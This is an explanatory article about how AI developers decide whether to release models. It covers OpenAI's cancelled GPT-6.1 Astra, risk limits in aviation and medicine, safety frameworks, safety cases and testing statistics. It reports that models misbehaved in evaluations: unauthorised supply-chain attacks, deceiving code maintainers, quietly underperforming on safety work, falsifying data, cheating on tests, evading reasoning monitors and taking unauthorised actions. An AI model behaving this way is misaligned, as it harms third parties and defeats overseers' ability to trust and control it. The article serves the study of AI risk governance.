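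Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but objected to how OpenAI had reached it. The Science Media Centre, a British press office, gathered their comments and published them as *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short, but wanted independent oversight and some way to find out how companies decide. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield saw it as a small step and asked for enforceable rules led by governments. Jackson argued that OpenAI had probably made the right decision, but that no private company should be making it.

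Barez also warned that if OpenAI trains the next model to do better on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the scores will improve even if the underlying fault remains. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. His concern is much like the problem with the thumbs-up ratings in 2025, and it is a practical concern because OpenAI plans to reuse the base model.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Jain gave no scores in the statement and didn't say where "the bar" was, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed it by a little or a lot.

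### No worse than the last model

Both decisions relied on comparing the new model with the one customers already had. OpenAI shipped the GPT-4o update because it seemed at least as good as the current version, and withdrew it when it turned out to be worse. The reported objection to GPT-6.1 Astra was that it was less honest and less likely to obey limits than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may also have minimum standards that are the same for every model, but the public evidence best fits a rule that a new model should be no worse than the last one.

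Written out, the rule requires that for every quality $k$ on the company's list,

$$q_k(\text{new}) \ge q_k(\text{old}) - \delta_k$$

where $q_k$ is the model's score on that quality and $\delta_k$ is a loss small enough to ignore. The company chooses both the list and the allowance. The GPT-4o update passed because sycophancy was not on the list. GPT-6.1 Astra failed although it was more capable, which means that OpenAI did not let a gain in one quality pay for a loss in another.

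The rule has advantages. A company doesn't have to say how honest an AI model should be in absolute terms, which nobody has settled. Engineers can run the old and new models through the same tests on the same day. If the new model fails, the old one is still available, so users keep what they had. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it was able to restore a working version within about a day.

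OpenAI doesn't apply the rule to everything, though. It released GPT-6 Astra even though, by its own account, the model "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as Transformer reported. A model's chain of thought is its written reasoning, and the decrease made Astra harder to supervise than the models it replaced. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the release, such as stronger protections elsewhere, but it means that OpenAI decides case by case which losses can stop a launch.

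Holding the score steady also does not hold the harm steady. The expected harm from a model that oversteps its instructions is roughly

$$H = n \, p \, h$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks people give it, $p$ is the share of tasks in which it oversteps, and $h$ is the average damage each time. A comparison of test scores looks only at $p$. If a new model is no more likely to overstep but people give it twice as many tasks, and its greater ability doubles the damage when it does overstep, the expected harm is four times as large. This matters for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as both the most capable model it had broadly deployed and the first to reach its Critical level for hacking.

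### An outside check on GPT-6 Astra

On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results on GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 would have replaced. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests AISI ran before the model's release. AISI gave the model a hacking exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the entire setting, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. AISI turned off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

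GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with shared code that other software relies on, in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In some attacks, it deceived the simulated people who maintained the code. AISI found that it behaved this way more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

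The 29.2% comes from hacking exercises with the filters off, so it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves for ordinary customers. The model also often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. In a comment Jackson quotes, Robert Kirk, who leads the AISI team that tests for this sort of behaviour, replied that the model's reasoning about this was uncertain and that it also attacked targets "it stated were real". If GPT-6 Astra is better than older models at detecting a simulation, and takes fewer precautions when it does, that could still explain part of the increase.

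Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the rule. On AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra was worse than its predecessors at staying within its authorisation. Failure to do so was one of OpenAI's two grounds for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but 25 days earlier the company had released GPT-6 Astra, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI could reasonably answer that the released product has its filters on, or that its own tests measured something different. An outsider would then need to know why OpenAI cancelled the second model for a tendency that filters could contain in the first.

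Once released, GPT-6 Astra also became the standard for judging its successor. If OpenAI had used AISI's test as the release criterion, a new model that attacked in 28% of the simulations would have counted as an improvement, no matter how much better GPT-5.5 had done on the test.

The older models were also a flawed baseline. During an earlier AISI exercise, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions it catalogued to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, which again had its filters off. A new model could match GPT-5.6 Sol and still occasionally take such actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. When a fault is that widespread, comparing a model with its predecessor shows whether the fault has got worse,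 but gives developers no reason to fix it.

### Faults that the comparison misses

A comparison also can't reveal a fault that nobody has looked for. In November 2026, two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model had been quietly doing worse work on some safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). If no launch test measured this, comparing the model with its predecessor could not have revealed it, just as the 2025 comparison could not reveal the flattery.

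Companies do add tests after such discoveries. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, has a section titled "Blocker Deception". The section title suggests a test for models that invent obstacles to avoid finishing a task. But a new test is most useful when the company also runs it on older models. Otherwise a fault that first appeared in GPT-6 Astra could look normal in GPT-6.2 Astra.

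Small declines are harder still to stop. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 2% of tasks, and the company's tests can't reliably detect an increase of less than one percentage point. After ten releases the rate could be nearly 12%, even though each model had seemed about as good as the last. The two Astra releases of autumn 2026 were eleven weeks apart, and at that pace ten releases would take about two years. Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the current one, the last in a series can end up barely better than a placebo.

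One remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed reference, such as the best score any earlier model achieved on each quality. The reference needs some upkeep, because tests change and sometimes contain mistakes. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations, because it had configured the evaluations wrongly. It had also updated some of its alignment tests, and it published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. To prevent drift, it would also have to run the updated tests on GPT-5.5 and other models that it no longer compares with each new release.

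Using the best earlier model as a fixed reference would stop standards from slipping, but that model may have been too dangerous. Baronchelli's comparison with brakes suggests a stricter rule, under which every model must meet a minimum standard regardless of how the last one performed. Somebody would have to choose that standard, and one that allowed no cheating could leave developers with nothing to release, given how often AISI finds it.

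## How much danger is acceptable in a released model

A minimum standard for AI models would need a written decision about how much danger to allow, which risk specialists call a risk acceptance criterion. Aviation, workplace safety and medicine each have their own way of writing one, but most of what AI developers have written is not a criterion of this kind.

### Risk limits in older industries

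Aviation regulators use a number, the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, explains where the figure comes from in its guidance on rule CS 25.1309. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all of an aircraft's systems together one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures this severe, and divided the allowance equally:

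$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

EASA admits that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. Even so, a manufacturer can calculate a failure rate for its design, and a regulator can reject the design if the rate is too high.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces, uses an upper and a lower boundary for the yearly risk of death. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have it imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for anyone. Between the two boundaries, an employer has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

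That phrase has had a fairly definite meaning since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 English case about a miner's death. An employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a new guard rail would cut the yearly risk of death for 1,000 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, preventing one death every twenty years. HSE's 2001 document valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth about £50,000 a year. An employer would have to install a rail that cost £60,000 a year, but could reasonably refuse one that cost £5 million.

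Medicine has no fixed limit on risk, because a risk that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be worth taking in a cancer drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps and what harm it does, as it explains in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). In February 2005 the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Yousry and colleagues (2006), in the New England Journal of Medicine, put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. Knowing this, the FDA allowed the drug back in June 2006 under a programme that registered patients and monitored them for the infection.

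This approach suits products whose users bear most of the risk. A patient with multiple sclerosis can decide that natalizumab is worth the risk, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack has made no such choice and may never have used the model. HSE wrote its stricter boundary for the public to protect people in a similar position.

### What a safety framework requires

HSE sets a level for the risk of death and leaves each employer to work out which activities exceed it. AI developers instead name dangerous abilities in their safety frameworks and, for each one, list the safeguards they must have in place once a model has it.

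The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

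Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has worked in a similar way. Under the May 2025 version, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a matching set of protections, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level. That month Anthropic applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before the company releases a model that has reached one, its September 2025 framework requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

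The policies are easiest to compare on biological weapons, which all three cover.

| Policy | Ability that sets off the safeguards | What the developer then needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | Real help for a novice in making a known biological or chemical weapon | Protection against misuse before release, and security controls |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (ASL-3) | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making such a weapon | Protection against misuse before release, and against theft of the weights |
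| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help for a group with modest resources to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Security controls, and a safety case that the company accepts before release |

None of these policies sets a level of danger at which the company promises never to release a model. Each threshold delays release until safeguards are in place, and the company chooses those safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic also moved away from its earlier promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

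The numbers in the frameworks mostly measure ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.8% on 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's threshold was 31%, roughly the 80th percentile among human experts. The result measures Astra's knowledge of virology, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is, or how likely one would have to be for OpenAI to withhold the model.

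Even when a test covers the right subject, its score leaves room for judgement. A model reaches High in AI research if it has the same effect, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra was tested on 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve, all from OpenAI's experiments, and it fixed 78% of them. Many people would call that the work of a capable engineer, but OpenAI put the result below its threshold and rated Astra below High.

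By OpenAI's definition, the "severe harm" it is trying to prevent would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but the framework gives no probability that would count as sufficient.

Such a figure might resemble HSE's guideline for industrial accidents. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, an accident that kills 1,000 people should happen less than once in 100,000 years. This is only an illustration, since HSE wrote the guideline for sites such as chemical plants. But the Preparedness Framework lacks a limit of this kind, which readers could criticize as too lax or too strict.

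### Twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

Other companies' frameworks have the same gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the French non-profit SaferAI compared twelve developers' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

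Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices. They could improve most in governance, where the imaginary company scored 75% and the median was 20%. Even the imaginary company scored only 39% in risk analysis, which is where a company would state how much risk it accepts.

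Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that anyone could check. SaferAI wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and to tie that limit to measurements of how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. If the model's measured danger crossed a set threshold, its safeguards would have to meet a matching threshold, and the company would pause if they couldn't.

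The low totals should be read with caution. SaferAI took its ideal from a framework its own staff had helped write, so a company that disagreed with that ideal would score badly for disagreeing. The researchers scored what companies had promised on paper, which may differ from what they do. The researchers also acknowledged that the scoring involved judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study dates from 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the overall ranking, because anyone can check the documents for the missing figure.

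The April 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues helps explain why companies have different criteria. In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria during planning, after deciding what the product is for, who will use it and where the system's boundaries lie. These decisions also determine which harms the organisation considers. A maker of insulin pumps can make these decisions fairly easily, but a frontier model has no single purpose, and what it can do depends on the tools and instructions other people give it. According to the paper, methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier models.

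So two careful companies could draw the boundaries differently and reach different criteria before either had tested anything. The standards they might consult also define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company that followed ISO 31000 could count a lost market as a risk alongside a cyberattack.

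The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it lets them choose the level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets this code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Following the code doesn't guarantee that a company's risks are acceptable. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies that have to comply, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

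California's law penalizes developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but SaferAI's researchers point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard to prove in court that a developer had broken a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently".

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

The most important use of a capability threshold so far began with an argument about whether OpenAI had already crossed it. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

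After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several critics thought the models fitted this description. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought a plain reading of the policy put them at Critical. But Johnson also saw how OpenAI could dispute this, since the flaws used in the break-in might not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It later called Astra the first model it had placed at this level, and said Astra had no part in the break-in.

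There was strong evidence that Astra could break into well-protected software. OpenAI's experts asked it to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

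The results of outside testing were a little less alarming. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI deserves credit for not using that result to argue for a lower rating.

OpenAI made the rating formal on September 1 and released Astra two days later, but it had been preparing since August 7, when it first warned about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

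### What the rating required, and what OpenAI did

The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. It also required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk both during development and at release.

OpenAI's halt was more limited than a strict reader might expect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to "parts of" Astra's development, including the two-week training pause, while smaller work continued under stricter controls. The company restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, four days before it formally rated the model Critical. OpenAI could answer that the model was not yet officially Critical, and that it had already written the new requirements by then. The wording helps OpenAI, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified its standards.

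During development, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its research systems more strictly, and monitored every use of Astra with tools. Before Astra became widely available inside the company, staff also had to run alignment tests that could block internal use.

When deciding whether to release Astra, OpenAI considered two ways the model could cause severe harm. A criminal might use it to attack a power grid or a bank, or the model might attack something without being asked.

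OpenAI trained Astra to refuse to help criminals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other systems check for abuse across a user's conversations, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release won't write a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and only a small group of testers had access to the advanced abilities at first.

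A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but it would be weak protection by itself. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the requests in the test were deliberately difficult. A serious attack would also need many useful answers in a row, which gives the other systems more chances to detect it. Still, the case for release depends heavily on those systems, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how well they all work together.

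OpenAI relied on alignment first and monitoring second to guard against unprompted attacks. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never attacked them.

That zero looks less convincing given that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulations. The two exercises used different settings, so both figures can be right, but they suggest that good behaviour in OpenAI's test doesn't carry over to every similar situation. On September 9 OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

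The evidence on monitoring, the backup safeguard, was mixed. When testers instructed Astra to attack a decoy, monitors that had access to both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. Monitors that had access only to its reasoning caught far fewer once Astra had information about them. In some of the attacks they missed, Astra had written no reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and that may well be true. But in its framework OpenAI promises an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and *Path to Astra* gives the 91.5% without saying what score would have been too low. The main figures show that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI was again comparing a model with its predecessor. That comparison doesn't account for how much more damage Astra could do.

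### OpenAI's rewrite and the move to safety cases

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had already decided that its framework was out of date. In the April 2025 version, it had promised an update before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on August 18, eleven days after it first thought Astra might have reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the old document dated from 2023, when a Critical model was still hypothetical.

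The biggest change since then came on September 28, when OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. These guidelines call for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model has scored. The old framework required extra safeguards in development only for models at or near a dangerous level. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into formal policy.

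It would like these documents to become safety cases eventually. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, the builder of an offshore oil platform might claim that a gas leak won't kill the crew. The builder would support this with smaller claims, such as that sensors will detect the leak and that the crew can escape in time, and provide evidence for each. A regulator can then challenge the weakest part of the argument.

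*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI model is safe to release. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If the model is too capable for that argument, the developer can argue that its controls would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it. The fourth argument, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have been shown to be credible.

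Astra's rating meant that OpenAI could not argue the model was unable to cause harm, at least by hacking. It had to rely on control and trust, which are harder to prove. A developer can show that a model is unable to do something by having skilled people try hard to get the model to do it and fail. To show that a model will behave well, the developer has to generalise from the situations it has tested to all the ones it hasn't.

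The September guidelines include some protection against wishful thinking. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must reply. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if staff discover a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alarm within a set time.

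On November 18, OpenAI added more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and release. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

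An outside assessor could check the 35 seconds with a stopwatch, whereas no one can check "sufficiently minimize". But the figure only measures how quickly OpenAI can react once somebody has noticed a problem. It doesn't set a limit on how much danger should remain in a model that the company lets run.

### Whether developers could state a tolerable risk

SaferAI's researchers give two reasons why a company should state how much risk it will tolerate. A company that states no figure still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders have to guess it from the company's safeguards. A stated figure also makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. Astra illustrates the first reason. OpenAI evidently judged Astra's remaining risk acceptable, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have released a model twice as dangerous.

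Defenders of the current approach reply that nobody can estimate these probabilities yet. Engineers can measure the failure rates of aircraft parts over millions of hours, but the chance that a criminal will use a new model to shut down a power grid depends on people's decisions, and there is no long record of similar events. OpenAI adds that AI systems show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes it hard to produce a safety case as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power.

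Bad estimates can also be worse than none. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers said about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions. An AI company under pressure to release a model could produce a similarly reassuring number.

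Aviation practice partly supports the defenders. Regulators require stricter development and checking methods for software whose failure would be more serious. They don't ask manufacturers to prove that a flight computer's software has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a fatal mistake, because nobody knows how to calculate that. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a related argument for AI, and urges governments to consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future rules.

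But a safety case can't fully replace a risk acceptance criterion, because it depends on one. It is meant to show that a system is "acceptably safe", and somebody has to decide what that means before anyone can judge whether the argument succeeds. If the company decides after seeing the evidence, the safety case may only explain a choice the company has already made.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long. OpenAI's dissent reports might catch an assumption like that, if their writers feel free to express unpopular views.

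As a compromise, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies state a tolerable level of risk and use it to set their capability thresholds. Companies would still base decisions about a model mainly on its capabilities, which they can measure more reliably than its risk. The risk estimate could then be rough, because no release would depend on its exact value, and outsiders could at least see what the thresholds were meant to achieve.

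The defenders are probably right that nobody can yet estimate a credible probability, but that is a weaker excuse for vague terms than they suggest. SaferAI objects to words like "acceptable" because they lack any measurable condition, and it would accept a qualitative one. Before testing begins, a company could promise not to release a model if outside experts with ordinary accounts can get it to write a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in a major browser. Nobody would need to estimate a probability, and the experts would know whether the company had kept its word. The company would still have to decide how many experts to invite and how long to give them.

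## How much testing is enough

Whatever its release criterion, a developer also has to decide when to stop testing. Testers never find every fault, and each extra week of testing delays a product that customers want. Statisticians can calculate how much a test that finds no faults proves, and software engineers have had a formula for the best release date since 1980. Both methods work only if the tests resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for AI models, partly because models can often detect that they are being tested.

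### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of its tasks, and testers give it $n$ independent tasks. The chance that they see no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3 tasks in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to 300 failures a day. To be equally confident of less than one failure a day, the testers would need three million tests without a failure.

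Small tests can easily miss a fault. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified the data. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra never falsified anything. By the formula, its failure rate under those conditions is below 1.5 in 10,000. That limit doesn't apply to prompts without the explanation, where the observed rate was more than ten times the limit.

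To get closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' work in Codex and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. A monitoring system flagged 34 of the results, or about 630 per million tasks, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged nothing at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. If the monitor would have caught every such action, the true rate is probably below 55 per million. But OpenAI's employees aren't typical customers, and the company treats these results mainly as evidence about internal use.

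The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, but their trials are much slower. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated, in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, how many miles of testing the cars would need. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

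That estimate assumes the cars drive perfectly. If they killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't establish safety by test-driving alone.

A 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects to the small fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would probably consist of customers' cars, so the company would be collecting its evidence after release, while the public took the risk.

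AI developers can run thousands of short simulated tasks at once, but long tasks are harder to test in large numbers. Astra's first successful attack on a browser took 29 hours. To show that a model fails at most once in a thousand tasks, testers would need 3,000 runs without a failure, and at 29 hours each, those would take almost ten years of running time. Testers could do many runs in parallel, but they would still have to pay for the computing and check what the model had done.

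### When another day of testing stops paying

Ordinary software also ships with faults, and engineers have a standard way of deciding how many to tolerate. In 1979 Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published a formula for how quickly testers find them. It assumes that a program starts with $a$ faults, that testers find a share $b$ of the remaining faults each day, and that engineers fix whatever the testers find. By day $t$, the expected number found is

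$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt})$$

The early days of testing are productive, and later ones turn up less and less. In 1980 the two used this to work out the cheapest time to release. Let $c_1$ be the cost of fixing a fault before release, $c_2$ the higher cost of dealing with it afterwards, and $c_3$ the cost of each further day. Originally $c_3$ covered only testing, but later researchers added a penalty for delay, which would include sales lost to competitors. The total cost is

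$$C(t) = c_1\,m(t) + c_2\,[a - m(t)] + c_3\,t$$

On day $t$, testers find about $ab\,e^{-bt}$ faults, and each one saves $c_2 - c_1$. They should stop when that saving has fallen to $c_3$, which happens at

$$T = \frac{1}{b}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{ab\,(c_2 - c_1)}{c_3}\right]$$

Suppose a program has 100 faults, testers find 5% of the remaining faults each day, and fixing a fault costs 1 unit of money before release and 10 afterwards. If each day of delay costs 5, the developer should test for 44 days and ship with 11 faults. If each day costs 20, it should test for 16 days and ship with 44 faults. If each day costs 45, it shouldn't test at all.

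The number of faults left at release is $c_3 / [b(c_2 - c_1)]$, which does not depend on $a$. The company therefore tests a worse program for longer but ships it with the same number of faults as a better one.

In practice engineers don't know $a$ and $b$, so they have to estimate them from the faults found so far. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, tried this on records of a real project with 397 known faults. They assumed that a fault cost $100 to fix before release and $15,000 after it. Their results illustrate why it is risky to stop testing the first time the estimates look good, as it is in a drug trial. The formula first indicated release after 30,500 units of testing time, but with hindsight the best time was 79,397. Releasing at 30,500 units would have cost $2.32 million, about 21% more than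 the minimum. Waiting until the formula had indicated release for a while, and releasing at 51,000 units, would have cost only about 0.3% more than the minimum.

Engineers can also require a minimum level of reliability, whatever delay costs. If the company in the example wants a 95% chance of getting through the first day after release without a failure, it must test the program for 91 days, assuming customers use it about as intensively as the testers did. Managers may accept less than their target, and Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2015) build that flexibility into the calculation in *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective*. In their example, the managers want 95% reliability but will tolerate anything down to 80%. For the company above, accepting 80% would cut testing from 91 days to 62.

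### Why the formula doesn't fit AI

An engineer who finds a fault in ordinary software can usually trace it to particular lines of code and change them. A developer that finds a fault in an AI model often has to train the model further, which can create new faults. OpenAI found this in 2025, when an update led GPT-4o to flatter users. Each round of training may leave the model with more faults than before, and it makes some earlier tests out of date.

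The formula also treats all faults as equally easy to find and equally harmful, which makes it a poor guide to rare catastrophes. If testers have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a particular fault on any day, there is about a 98% chance that they will miss it in 44 days of testing. The faults that remain are mostly hard to trigger, and some of them could be very harmful. Criminals may also search for them, so a fault that ordinary users would almost never meet can still cause a disaster.

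Another problem is that the company counts only its own costs. Suppose each fault left in the program costs the company 10, as before, and other people another 90. If the company counted the full 100, it would test for much longer.

| Cost of each day's delay | Whose costs count | Cost of a fault after release | Days of testing | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The company's | 10 | 44 | 11 |
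| 5 | Everyone's | 100 | 92 | 1 |
| 20 | The company's | 10 | 16 | 44 |
| 20 | Everyone's | 100 | 64 | 4 |

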